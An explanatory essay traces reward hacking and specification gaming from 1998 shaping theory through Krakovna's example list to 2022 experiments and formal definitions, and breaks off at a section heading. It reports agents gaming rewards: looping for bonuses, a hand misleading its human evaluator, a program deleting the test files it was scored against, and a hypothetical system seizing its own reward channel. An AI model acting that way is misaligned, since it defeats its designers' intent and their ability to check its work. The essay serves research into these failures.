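# Reward hacking, specification gaming and reward misspecification: do the newer terms name anything new?

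## 1998 to 1999: reward shaping and the first theory of rewards that mislead

Researchers in artificial intelligence call it reward hacking when a system scores well on the objective its designers gave it but fails to do what they wanted. Specification gaming is a closely related term for behaviour that meets the letter of an objective without achieving the intended outcome, in any kind of system, including those that do not learn from rewards. Both terms became common in AI safety after 2016, but the reinforcement learning literature of 1998 and 1999 already contained examples of agents that collected their rewards without doing their jobs, and a theorem about when this can happen. Whether the newer terms name anything new depends a good deal on what that older work covered.

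### Learning from rewards

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act in an environment. At each step the agent is in some state (a square on a grid, say, or the lean and speed of a bicycle), takes an action, and lands in a new state. A reward function gives it a number for that step. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, and training adjusts the policy to raise the return, which Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes as a sum over the steps to come:

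G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, so the agent gets a higher return by reaching it sooner. Because the return usually depends partly on chance, the agent's goal is to maximize the expected return, which is the average over the possible outcomes. An optimal policy is one that achieves the highest expected return.

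Nothing in this machinery refers to what the designer had in mind, so it helps to distinguish the true reward from the proxy reward. The true reward ranks behaviour as the designer would, and often nobody has written it down. The proxy reward is the one the agent trains on. Reward misspecification is a mismatch between the two, whether or not any agent exploits it. Reward hacking, strictly, means that an agent gains proxy reward at the expense of true reward. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the more general claim that once people aim at a measure, it stops being a reliable guide to the thing it measured.

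Designers who know the true reward may still train on a different one, mostly because the true reward comes too rarely. An agent learning to ride a bicycle may fall over thousands of times and learn nothing if it is rewarded only for reaching a distant goal. The lecture slides *Shaping* (Parr, 2024) give an everyday example of the remedy. To teach a dog to fetch slippers, a trainer rewards it first for going into the closet, then for going near the slippers, then for picking them up. Psychologists call this shaping, and the course notes *Reward Shaping* trace it to B. F. Skinner's work with animals in 1938. In reinforcement learning, reward shaping means adding rewards along the way so that the agent learns the task faster.

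### A bicycle and a soccer robot

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to keep a bicycle upright while riding it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal and did not penalize it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. It was rewarded on the half of each lap that approached the goal and lost nothing on the other half, so it could keep collecting reward without ever reaching the goal. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a slide lecture on the theorem that followed, quotes their diagnosis that the circling "was actually rewarded by the reinforcement function".

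(Retellings have loosened the story. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, have the bicycle circling the goal, and in Parr's version the bonus is for balancing. The 1998 wording has it circling the start.)

The other stock example is a soccer-playing robot that earned a reward for touching the ball and learned to stand next to it and vibrate. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) retells the example from *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999). According to Parr, the rewards for repeated touches eventually add up to more than the robot could earn by scoring.

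In both cases the final goal was sound. The designer added a bonus for something on the way to it, and the agent found a loop that earned the bonus repeatedly (a boat in a racing game would do the same in 2016). In their 1998 textbook, which Marklund and colleagues quote, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto warned more generally that an agent rewarded for subgoals "might find a way to achieve them without achieving the real goal".

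So the failure was familiar, but it had no special name. Ng and colleagues wrote of well-known "bugs" in shaping procedures. Stuart Russell, one of those colleagues, later co-wrote *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024), which uses the term "reward-hacking" to mean convergence to behaviour that maximises the combined reward to the detriment of the real one. Forbes and colleagues likewise describe the bicycle and the soccer robot as cases in which an agent may "hack" the shaping reward. For this kind of failure, the newer term is a new name for an old problem.

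### Which bonuses are safe

Ng and colleagues wanted to know which bonuses a designer can add without changing what the best policy is. Their answer begins by giving every state s a score, Φ(s), its potential. The score can be anything: closeness to the goal, the number of subgoals done so far. The bonus for going from state s to state s' by action a is then

F(s, a, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

or the discounted potential of the new state minus the potential of the old one. An agent that climbs to a higher potential earns the difference, and an agent that slides back pays it. Adding such an F to a reward function leaves the optimal policies exactly as they were. This is potential-based shaping.

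The reason is a cancellation. Follow the agent along a path s₀, s₁, s₂, s₃ and write down what the bonus contributes to the return, with each step's discount included:

- step one: γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)
- step two: γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)
- step three: γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)

Step two subtracts the γΦ(s₁) that step one added, step three subtracts the γ²Φ(s₂) that step two added, and so on. The formula includes γ because each term is subtracted one step after it is added, when rewards are discounted by another factor of γ. After N steps, the total is γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀). As N grows, γᴺ shrinks towards zero, leaving −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent starts.

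Klassen points out that the same shift applies to every policy, so near-optimal policies stay near-optimal too. The whole ranking of policies also stays the same, and the formal definition of a hackable pair, introduced in 2022, depends on this property.

However, if an episode ends after a finite number of steps, γᴺΦ(s_N) does not vanish, and an agent that can influence where it finishes can collect it as reward. Forbes and colleagues credit a 2017 paper by Grzes with the fix, which is to set the potential to zero at the last step.

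An undiscounted example in Klassen's slides shows the difference between a safe bonus and an unsafe one. A bicycle starts at the first of four positions in a row. Each step forward or back between positions gives a reward of −1, and a final step from the fourth position reaches the goal and gives 100. Going straight to the goal therefore earns 97. Now add a bonus of 3 for each forward step between positions. A forward step then earns +2 and a backward step still earns −1, so the bicycle can go back and forth indefinitely, gaining 1 on each round trip.

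If the backward step also carries a penalty of 3, the loop no longer yields a net gain. A forward step nets +2 and a backward step −4, so the round trip totals −2, the same as without the bonus. This version is potential-based, with potentials of −9, −6, −3 and 0 for the four positions and 0 for the goal.

| Route | Original reward | Bonus of 3 forward only | Bonus of 3 forward, charge of 3 back |
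| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Straight to the goal | 97 | 106 | 106 |
| One round trip first | 95 | 107 | 104 |
| Ten round trips first | 77 | 116 | 86 |

The last column is 9 higher than the original on every route, and 9 is −Φ of the starting position. The order of the routes is reversed in the middle column.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If a change to the reward is neither potential-based nor a multiplication of every reward by the same positive number, it may make a worse policy look best, unless one knows more about the environment. A bonus that adds a net reward around some loop is harmless where the loop's other penalties are large enough, but there will be some environment where they are too small. In the bicycle example, a forward bonus of 1 with no penalty for going back is not potential-based, but the straight route stays best because the round trip nets −1. The round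 trip gains reward only when the bonus exceeds 2. The converse therefore concerns what a designer can guarantee without knowing the environment. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that people sometimes take it to mean that all useful shaping must be potential-based, which is more than Ng and colleagues proved.

According to *Reward Shaping*, in 1975 Porteus had already established a result similar to the first half of the theorem and called it the transformation method; Ng and colleagues re-established it in 1999 and added the partial converse.

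### From the theorem to practice

A potential can change how quickly an agent finds the best policy, even though it cannot change which policy is best. The most helpful potential is the value of each state, meaning the expected return from there under an optimal policy. Nobody knows that in advance, but a rough estimate will do. Ng and colleagues tried one on a grid with the start and the goal in opposite corners, where each step gave a reward of −1 and an attempted move succeeded 80 per cent of the time and otherwise went in a random direction. Their potential was minus the distance to the goal, divided by 0.8, which is roughly minus the number of steps still to go. The agent learned faster with it. Murphy reports a later result that explains why this is safe. When the agent keeps a separate estimate for every state, adding a potential Φ is equivalent to starting those estimates at Φ and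 letting experience correct them.

It is less clear how widely practitioners adopted this. Parr tells students that after the 1999 paper "everybody changed how they do shaping". Jeon, Heim and colleagues write in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* that most successful reinforcement learning in robotics has relied on simpler bonuses without the guarantee. Theirs is the better evidence for robotics because they cite the systems they mean.

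Jeon and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to run, with bonuses for staying upright, keeping its height and moving its legs symmetrically, first as plain bonuses and then in potential-based form. The potential-based form sped up learning only marginally, but it made tuning easier because results depended much less on how heavily the designers weighted each term. The discounted formula made learning unstable, so they set γ to 1 inside the bonus while keeping a discount of 0.99 in the return. They acknowledged that this gives up the guarantee that the bonus leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The terms no longer cancel exactly, so at every step the agent keeps about a hundredth of the potential of the state it has reached, a small reward for being in high-potential states.

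### The reward that the theorem takes for granted

The theorem relates two reward functions, the base reward and the base reward plus a bonus, and has no term for what the designer wants. If the soccer robot's base reward had been one point per touch of the ball and nothing else, potential-based shaping would have left vibrating next to the ball exactly as attractive as before. Murphy separates reward hacking, where the reward function is wrong, from reward shaping, where it is right but gives rewards too rarely to learn from. By that division, the 1999 guarantee applies only to shaping, although the word "hacking" has since spread to both.

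The guarantee is therefore most useful where the true reward is easy to write down, such as for scoring a goal or reaching a destination by bicycle. Marklund and colleagues examine a case where the reward is not easy to write down and an agent's designers try to learn it from people's choices. A person who picks vegetables over ice cream may like vegetables, or may dislike them and want to be healthy. A method that cannot tell the difference will reward eating vegetables as though it were the person's goal, even when the goal is health.

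They use a three-state environment to show how much damage this can do. The agent starts in a waiting state, where each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability ε. Success takes it to an intermediate state with a reward of −1, where it can stay or move on to the goal. The goal gives a large reward M and returns the agent to the waiting state. If M = 100 and ε = 0.01, an agent that keeps going for the goal averages about 0.97 per step, while one that stays in the intermediate state averages −1, the worst possible result. Now suppose a proxy reward gives 5 in the intermediate state, which seems plausible because that state is on the way to the goal. Under the proxy, staying there averages 5 per step and going for the goal averages about 1.03, so the agent stays in the intermediate state.

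Marklund and colleagues prove that a small error is enough to produce this outcome in this environment. If the proxy mixes any fixed share of each state's value into the true reward, however small, the worst policy scores best under the proxy once M is large enough and ε small enough. Value is also the ideal potential for shaping. Rewarding the agent for the change in value between one state and the next speeds up learning without changing which policy is best, but rewarding it for the value of the state it is in can make a bad policy score best. They also show that a common way of learning rewards from human choices can recover value instead of reward. A designer who trains on that learned signal has no correct base reward whose best policy shaping could preserve.

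## 2016 to 2021: the new names and the lists of examples

The shaping theorem assumes that the base reward is correct. In 2016 AI safety researchers took up the case where that reward is wrong, and they called part of this problem reward hacking. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists reward hacking among five research problems about accidents, which it defines as harmful behaviour that a system's designers did not intend.

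### An imaginary cleaning robot

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses a robot that cleans offices as its running example. A robot rewarded for seeing no messes can close its eyes, and one rewarded for each mess it cleans up can make more messes. Its designers might notice that a robot usually uses more bleach when it cleans more, and reward it for using bleach, but then it can pour the bleach down the drain. Each objective has an easy solution that maximizes it but "perverts the spirit of the designer's intent".

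This usage is narrower than the strict definition of reward hacking. A robot that knocks over a vase to clean faster gains proxy reward at the expense of true reward, but Amodei and colleagues treat this as a separate problem, negative side effects. They also include failures that the 1999 theory did not cover, because Ng and colleagues had treated the reward function as a fixed part of the problem. Amodei and colleagues pointed out that some physical device has to compute the reward, and that an agent may be able to reach it. An agent might get an enormous score by triggering a bug in the code that computes the reward. An agent playing a board game might tamper with the sensor that counts its points, which researchers call wireheading.

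"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" made almost no use of the older work. None of its 170 references is a paper on reward shaping. The nearest are Sutton and Barto's 1998 textbook and a 2000 paper by Ng and Russell on inferring rewards from behaviour. The paper says that "less prior work exists" on wrong objective functions than on problems that arise during learning, such as exploring safely. That comparison may be true, but the paper omits the bicycle and the soccer robot, which were real reinforcement learning agents that behaved as its hypothetical cleaning robot does.

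Amodei and colleagues added an argument that the failures belong together because they have general causes, and can't be explained just by saying that each designer was careless and should have picked a better objective. They gave several such causes: agents see only part of the world, complicated systems have more bugs, and a measure that tracks success under ordinary conditions can stop tracking it once an agent optimizes it hard. The 2016 argument is much broader than the 1999 theorem, which identified one such cause exactly, but it has no theorem to support it.

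### Krakovna's list

Other names followed. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), about an agent that drove a racing boat in circles, describes the failure as one "where you misspecify your reward function". Leike, Martic and colleagues called it reward gaming in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), and built test environments in which a performance function hidden from the agent records how well it really did. By the time of Manheim's *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the names for such failures also included Goodhart's law, Campbell's law and "Proxyeconomics".

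Victoria Krakovna, a safety researcher at DeepMind, chose the term "specification gaming" for a list of examples that she published in April 2018 in the post *Specification gaming examples in AI*. She gave the term its present meaning of satisfying the letter of an objective but not its intent. She wrote that this "occurs when the objective is poorly specified", an explanation older than the term. She called the category "somewhat vague" and tried to restrict it to clear hacks, leaving out solutions that are merely not very good. The list began with 30 examples, most of them from earlier lists by the writer Gwern Branwen and the researchers Catherine Olsson and Alex Irpan, and from a collection of anecdotes by Joel Lehman and colleagues.

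A copy of the spreadsheet *Specification Gaming Examples* stored in 2024 includes the 1998 bicycle and the 1999 soccer robot, and credits both to Branwen. It describes the bicycle as circling the goal, as other retellings do. Ten of its roughly 60 entries date from before 2000. The oldest concern Eurisko, a program Douglas Lenat wrote in the early 1980s. Among other things, Eurisko earned points by falsely entering its own name as the author of valuable items.

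### Evolution without rewards

About two dozen entries come from evolutionary search, which has no rewards in the reinforcement learning sense. The program keeps a population of candidate designs, scores each one with a fitness function, and breeds new designs from the high scorers, with small random changes. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) reports 32 of the stories that researchers in the field sent in when asked. Until then the stories had mostly circulated by word of mouth.

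In 1994 Karl Sims tried to evolve simulated creatures that could walk, scoring them on their average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. The search produced tall, rigid creatures that gained enough speed to score well by falling over. Some somersaulted to go further.

In 1997, Robert Feldt wanted software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier. The plane catches a cable attached to two drums, and the software sets how hard to press on the drums. Feldt found nearly perfect solutions almost at once, which made him suspicious. They used forces so large that the simulator could not store the number, which rolled over to zero. Zero force meant no stress on the plane, cable or pilot, so the solutions got a perfect score.

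Jon Bird and Paul Layzell had a similar surprise with real hardware in 2002. They were searching for a circuit that would oscillate by itself, but the search produced a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. Amodei and colleagues cite this circuit as an early example of reward hacking.

Lehman and colleagues file Sims's falling creatures under "misspecified fitness functions", and they think such mistakes are probably the most common way that evolutionary search surprises its users. A reinforcement learning researcher would have described a bad reward in similar terms. Lehman and colleagues list Feldt's aircraft separately, under solutions that exploit bugs. Krakovna's term covers both cases, along with the soccer robot. Researchers in the two fields had long run into the same problem, but they had no common term for it before these lists.

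### Five causes

By 2020 the list had about 60 examples. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, discussed the possible causes and blamed the way people specify the task, not the learning algorithm, which works as it should. They noted that an ingenious exploit is a good sign to someone who only wants to know how good an algorithm is. A reader of the 1999 paper would have agreed that the fault lies in the task specification, but would not have recognized every cause in *Specification gaming* as a misspecified reward.

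**Bad shaping.** The designers of the racing boat wanted it to finish the course quickly, but it went round in circles, hitting the same green blocks. Krakovna and colleagues explain this with the 1999 condition: the blocks gave a shaping reward that was not potential-based, and the boat could collect it again on every lap. The bicycle's shaping reward had the same flaw.

However, according to an article from the Manhattan Institute, a think tank, a player can win the game without crossing the finish line. If the agent trained only on points from the blocks, there was no base reward for finishing, and making the block rewards potential-based would have made every route equally good. The reward was misspecified either way, but in that case applying the theorem would not have fixed it.

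Popov and colleagues wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. They rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, measured while the arm was not touching the block. The arm flipped the block upside down. A fuller reward would also have required the top face to be above the bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. Such conditions are easy to leave out because nobody stacking blocks by hand thinks about them. This reward is misspecified in the plainest sense, since it describes the outcome incompletely. Shaping theorems don't apply because the error is in the base reward.

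An agent can also fool a reward learned from human feedback. Christiano and colleagues used such a reward to train a simulated hand to grasp an object. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, so that it looked to the evaluator as if it was grasping it. The proxy reward was wrong because the evaluator saw only one camera angle and the agent moved in a way that misled them, although no designer had written a bad formula. Learned rewards can also generalize badly. One entry on the list describes an agent playing the Atari game *Hero* that exploited a learned reward for shots that only just missed a spider. A reader in 1999 could have called these rewards misspecified but could have said little about how they became so.

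Some examples involve bugs in the simulator. In one, a simulated robot that was learning to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. It is more natural to blame the simulator's physics than the reward, though one can insist that the reward should have ruled this out. Krakovna and colleagues cover such cases by widening "task specification" to include the training environment as well as the reward. They argue that the problem would also arise outside simulators, because the designer of a real traffic system could just as easily assume, without noticing, that its software has no security holes. This extension is reasonable, but it makes "misspecification" mean any false assumption about the task, which is broader than the idea in the 1999 papers.

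**Reward tampering** occurs when an agent acting in the real world interferes with the process that produces or stores its reward. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a traffic system that makes people's preferences easier to satisfy by nudging them towards destinations that are easy to reach, and a very advanced system that takes over its computer and sets its own reward to a high value. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) separates tampering with the reward function from tampering with its inputs, and describes design principles that would remove an agent's incentive to do either. Choosing better reward values does not solve the problem, since the agent can change them. Of the five causes, reward tampering is the furthest from anything in the shaping literature.

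It was also the one with the least evidence. In a discussion of her list, Krakovna said that it contained no real example of an agent gaining control of its reward channel. The closest case may involve GenProg, a program that repairs faulty software by evolutionary search. In one experiment, it scored candidate repairs by comparing their output with correct answers stored in text files. One candidate deleted the files, and the test then gave every candidate a perfect score because there was nothing left to compare against.

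The 2020 post also claims that the same slight misspecification can do more damage as algorithms improve, because a very good algorithm may find an intricate exploit that a weaker one would miss. This claim does not depend on any of the labels above, and a list of anecdotes cannot test it. Testing it requires training agents of different ability on the same flawed reward, which researchers did in 2022.

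### What sixty examples can show

The list is good evidence that specification gaming happens in many kinds of system, including evolved creatures, circuits, program repair, Atari games, robot arms and learned rewards. It doesn't show how often gaming happens, because contributors sent in the cases they found striking and nobody recorded the many training runs in which an agent did more or less what its designers wanted. We also can't infer from the list that gaming became more common after 2016, because by then people had started looking for it.

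It is also unclear what should count as specification gaming. Krakovna and colleagues contrast the flipped Lego block with Move 37, an unexpected move by the Go program AlphaGo in its second game against Lee Sedol that experts came to admire. They place both on a spectrum and concede that there is no objective way to tell the two kinds of solution apart. A circuit that Adrian Thompson evolved in the 1990s is similarly hard to classify. It distinguished two tones as intended, but it relied on quirks of one particular chip and stopped working well when Thompson disabled parts that were not connected to the main circuit. Krakovna's spreadsheet lists it as specification gaming, while Lehman and colleagues put it among the unexpected but valid solutions. Which is right depends on whether Thompson wanted a circuit that worked on that chip or one that would work on any chip, and the fitness function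 does not specify which.

Krakovna later estimated that the list had taken her about ten hours. She credited other people with most of the work and thought it had caught on partly because it was fun. She had used it in research, to help separate badly designed rewards from badly implemented ones, and also to persuade people that safety problems need general solutions. People who hear one example tend to reply that the designer can simply close that loophole, which is harder to say after hearing fifty.

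The anecdotes only partly support her. Physicists working with William Punch used evolutionary search to look for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and the search placed all the atoms at the same point. They corrected their model, but the search found another physically impossible arrangement, and they gave up. GenProg's users, however, closed its loopholes one after another and got working repairs. Fifty examples show that designers regularly fail to foresee exploits. Whether designers can keep fixing these exploits depends on how much harm each one does before someone notices, and exploits in a simulation usually do no harm.

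### The view from reward design

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), reinforcement learning researchers Knox, Allievi and colleagues examined the reward functions in 19 published papers on self-driving cars. They referred readers to Krakovna's list but objected that "reward hacking" and "specification gaming" unfairly imply that the agent is at fault for correctly optimizing a flawed objective. They preferred "learnable loopholes". Krakovna and colleagues also blame the specification, so the two groups disagree only about the words.

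Unlike collecting anecdotes, their method finds flaws without training anything. They compare a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway with leaving the car parked. Everyone would prefer the parked car, but seven of the nine reward functions for which they could do the calculation gave the drive that crashed a higher return. A simplified example from Knox's later lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, shows how this happens. If each step of progress earns 1 and a crash subtracts 1, four steps and a crash total 3, while staying parked totals 0.

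A reward function can rank these outcomes correctly and still tolerate too much risk. Suppose a successful trip is worth 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. If p is the probability of success, driving and staying parked come out equal when

10p − 50(1 − p) = 0

which gives p = 5/6. The agent should therefore drive whenever the chance of a crash is below one in six. When Knox and colleagues ran this test on the nine published functions, none required safer driving than their rough estimate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. (One of the nine was for a racing game, where the comparison is unfair.)

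Thirteen of the 19 papers used reward shaping, such as a bonus for keeping the car near the centre of its lane. Knox and colleagues studied eight of these closely. In all eight, the designers neither separated the bonuses from the true reward nor discussed whether the bonuses changed the best policy. Parr's remark that everybody changed how they do shaping after 1999 does not fit this sample.

Yet they found no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in the driving papers. They suspect that designers had removed such loopholes by trial and error, since a designer who sees a car going in circles adjusts the reward and trains again. All eight groups that described their design process to them had worked this way. Nearly all the rewards in this sample were therefore misspecified, but none led to spectacular reward hacking. That is a good reason to keep separate words for a flaw in the reward and for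 behaviour that exploits it, whatever one thinks of the word "hacking".

Safety researchers had not always defined their terms carefully. In the same slides, from 2024, Knox supplies new definitions for two safety terms, commenting that "Precise definitions couldn't be found". The terms are "outer alignment", which concerns whether an AI system has been given the right problem, and "outcome-based learning". But reward hacking already had a formal definition by then. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) provides it and cites both the 1999 shaping paper and the 2020 post.

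## 2022: an experiment and a formal definition

In 2020 Krakovna and colleagues claimed that better algorithms can do more damage with the same flawed reward. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt tested this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022). They specified a true reward and a proxy for each task, trained agents of different ability on the proxy alone, and scored them on the true reward. Later that year Joar Skalse, Nikolaus Howe and colleagues published the formal definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. Nearly every misspecified reward is hackable under that definition, but the larger agents in the experiment hacked only about half of the proxies they were trained on.

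### Nine flawed rewards

Pan and colleagues used four simulated environments: road traffic, a government's response to COVID, the Atari game *Riverraid*, and insulin treatment for a patient with type 1 diabetes. They built nine proxies and sorted them into three classes. A misweighted proxy counts the right things but gets their relative importance wrong. A proxy with an ontological error measures something other than the intended concept. A proxy with an error of scope covers too small an area or too short a time.

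| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | Class | Did true reward fall as networks grew? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | Misweighting | No |
| Traffic | Penalty for lane changes too small | Misweighting | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commute time | Ontological | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Scope | Yes, suddenly |
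| COVID | Penalty for harm to health too small | Misweighting | No |
| COVID | Political cost left out | Ontological | Yes, suddenly |
| *Riverraid* | Too little weight on smooth movement | Misweighting | No |
| *Riverraid* | Penalty for shooting added | Ontological | No |
| Glucose | Health risk replaces cost of treatment | Ontological | Yes, gradually |

In the clearest case, the agent drives a car that has to join a highway from an on-ramp, and a standard model of human driving controls the other cars. The true reward favours short commutes, while the proxy favours high average speed. Agents with small neural networks merge, which slows the cars on the highway a little, but agents with larger networks stop on the ramp and stay there. Suppose ten cars, including the agent's, would average 22 metres per second if the agent merged, and the other nine would do 25 if it stopped. Stopping would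 raise the average speed to 22.5, but the agent's car would never finish its commute.

The COVID and glucose cases are less obviously failures, because some designers would have been pleased with either result. In the COVID case, the training reward left out the political unrest that rules may cause when people see no sign of infection. Larger networks imposed social distancing earlier and kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low, but the true reward fell because it counted that unrest. In the glucose case, larger networks lowered the patient's medical risk but used more insulin, which made treatment more expensive for a patient who could not easily afford it.

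True reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of them it fell sharply at some network size, where the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour. Extrapolating from the smaller networks would not have predicted these sharp drops. Pan and colleagues therefore tried to detect bad policies by comparing each policy's actions with those of a trusted policy. Each detector they reported scored below 60 per cent in at least one setting, on a measure where guessing scores 50.

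They also varied ability in other ways. In *Riverraid*, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it. Finer control of the cars, and more virus testing in the COVID simulation, lowered the true reward while the proxy reward stayed about the same. These two results support the worry about ability, but they are not strictly reward hacking, because the proxy reward did not rise.

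Pan and colleagues tested whether hacking occurs only where the proxy is a poor guide from the start. They measured the correlation between proxy reward and true reward over 30 runs of each policy, once very early in training and once at the policy's best proxy score. The correlation was lower after training but usually still high, and true reward fell anyway. Correlation did matter, because the most highly correlated pairs showed no hacking and the highway merge, the only case with a negative correlation, showed the most.

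### The proxies that larger networks did not hack

In the other four cases the proxy was misspecified, but larger networks did no harm. One *Riverraid* proxy rewarded the plane for staying alive while shooting as little as possible. The true reward was the game score, and the proxy left out most of what earns points. Agents with larger networks shot less but flew better and survived longer, and their scores went up because the game gives points for passing checkpoints.

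These four cases are not entirely clear-cut. Some agents trained on one *Riverraid* proxy found a bug that holds the plane still at the start of a level while the game continues, which let them survive without shooting. With the other *Riverraid* proxy, longer training lowered the true reward. The count of four out of nine therefore reflects only the effect of larger networks, and it might have been lower if another kind of ability had been increased. Three of the four were misweightings, and only one misweighting led to hacking, but nine cases are too few to show that misweighting is the safer mistake, especially as Pan and colleagues chose the weights themselves.

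Even so, the experiment measured the effect of an agent's ability, which the shaping theorem leaves out. Ng and colleagues had asked whether a bonus changes which policy is best, and the answer does not depend on whether an agent can find that policy. Pan and colleagues varied the agent's ability and showed that the same flawed reward can be harmless with one agent and harmful with another. They did this without the older theory and do not cite Ng's 1999 paper, though they cite Knox and colleagues on driving rewards and mention Atari agents that circle to collect a small reward, much as the bicycle did.

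### Hackable pairs

Skalse and colleagues define a relation between two reward functions. Write J₁(π) for the expected return of policy π under the first reward and J₂(π) for its expected return under the second. The rewards form a hackable pair if there are two policies π and π′ for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

so that switching from one policy to the other raises one return and lowers the other. If there are no such policies, the pair is unhackable. A tie under one reward is not enough to make a pair hackable.

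The paper's example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values the rooms equally, so the true reward is [1, 1, 1]. If the proxy counts only the attic, [1, 0, 0], then cleaning just the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner would prefer two clean rooms to one. This makes the pair of rewards hackable. The proxy [1, 1, 0], which leaves out only the kitchen, is unhackable as long as the robot either cleans a room or leaves it. A plan that scores higher on this proxy cleans at least one more room out of the attic and bedroom. The other plan can make up at most one room by cleaning the kitchen, so its true reward is never higher.

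However, this stops being true once the robot can decide at random which rooms to clean. In the last two rows of the table, one robot cleans the attic half the time and does nothing else, and the other cleans the attic 40 per cent of the time and always cleans the kitchen.

| Policy | Proxy [1, 0, 0] | Proxy [1, 1, 0] | True reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attic only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom and kitchen | 0 | 1 | 2 |
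| Attic with probability 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Attic with probability 0.4, kitchen for certain | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.4 |

The robot that cleans less scores higher on both proxies, 0.5 to 0.4, because a small gain in the attic now outweighs a whole kitchen. It scores lower on the true reward, 0.5 to 1.4.

Ignoring small differences in value can also make a proxy hackable, even when chance plays no part. A proxy that values the three rooms equally is unhackable if they are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, but hackable if the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2. It then scores the attic and bedroom above the kitchen alone, though together they are worth only 2.5. Skalse and colleagues found no simple rule for which details a designer can safely leave out.

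### Why almost every proxy is hackable

Their main theorem concerns stationary policies, which choose each action with a probability that depends only on the current state. Two rewards are unhackable over the set of all such policies only if they rank every policy in the same order, which makes them equivalent, or if one of them is constant, giving every policy the same expected return. The result also holds when the set includes only the policies within a fixed margin of the best, however small that margin is.

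The proof uses visit counts. A policy's visit count F(s, a) is the expected number of times it takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted in the same way as later rewards. Its expected return is then a weighted sum over all states and actions:

J = Σ R(s, a) F(s, a)

Each policy is then a point in a space with one axis for every state-action pair. A reward function is a direction in that space, and a policy's expected return measures how far its point lies in that direction. Policies with the same return lie on a flat surface perpendicular to that direction.

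Take one policy and two rewards that point in neither the same direction nor opposite directions. The two sheets through that policy cross, leaving a wedge of points that are better under one reward and worse under the other. Policies that randomize fill a solid region of the space, so some policy lies in the wedge, and the pair is hackable. The sheets coincide only when the rewards point the same way, so they are equivalent, or in opposite ways, so they rank policies in opposite orders. A robot that must either clean each room or leave it has only the eight corners of a cube to choose from, and none of them happens to lie in a wedge for the proxy [1, 1, 0]. If the robot could randomize, its policies would fill the cube, and some would lie in those wedges.

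For a finite set of policies, such as all those that never randomize, Skalse and colleagues prove that every reward has an unhackable partner that is neither equivalent nor constant. To find one, gradually turn the reward's direction until it points the opposite way. Two policies must tie before they can swap places in the ranking, and the reward at the first such tie is a partner. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a small correction: the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line, because then a reward can only rank them forwards, backwards or all equal. The exception doesn't help a designer much, because the partner may differ from the true reward only in scoring two policies as equal, and so may be no easier to write down.

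### The link to potential-based shaping

Potential-based shaping changes every policy's expected return by the same amount, so it always gives an equivalent pair. A bonus without that property can give a hackable pair. The forward-only bonus in the four-position bicycle example gives a hackable pair because it favours round trips that the original reward penalizes.

Skalse and colleagues cite Ng and colleagues among earlier researchers who treated two rewards as equivalent if they rank policies alike. They present unhackability as a relaxation of that idea, since it also lets a proxy break or create ties. Their theorem shows that, over all stationary policies, this relaxation adds only constant rewards, which are useless for training. The proof uses potential-based shaping, which can change a reward without changing the ranking, to help work out how many independent ways policies' visit counts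 can vary.

Skalse and Abate then listed every way two rewards can differ and still rank all policies alike, in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). A designer can apply potential-based shaping, multiply the reward by a positive number, or move reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing its average. Together, the two results show that these are the only changes to a true reward that leave a useful, unhackable proxy when the agent may follow any stationary policy. Ng and colleagues had already identified shaping and multiplication in 1999.

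The results still answer different questions. The 1999 converse is about which bonuses keep the best policy optimal when the designer doesn't know the environment. The 2022 theorem assumes a fixed environment but covers every comparison between policies, including those between two bad policies. Its condition is more demanding, though it uses the same mathematics.

### Hackable is not the same as hacked

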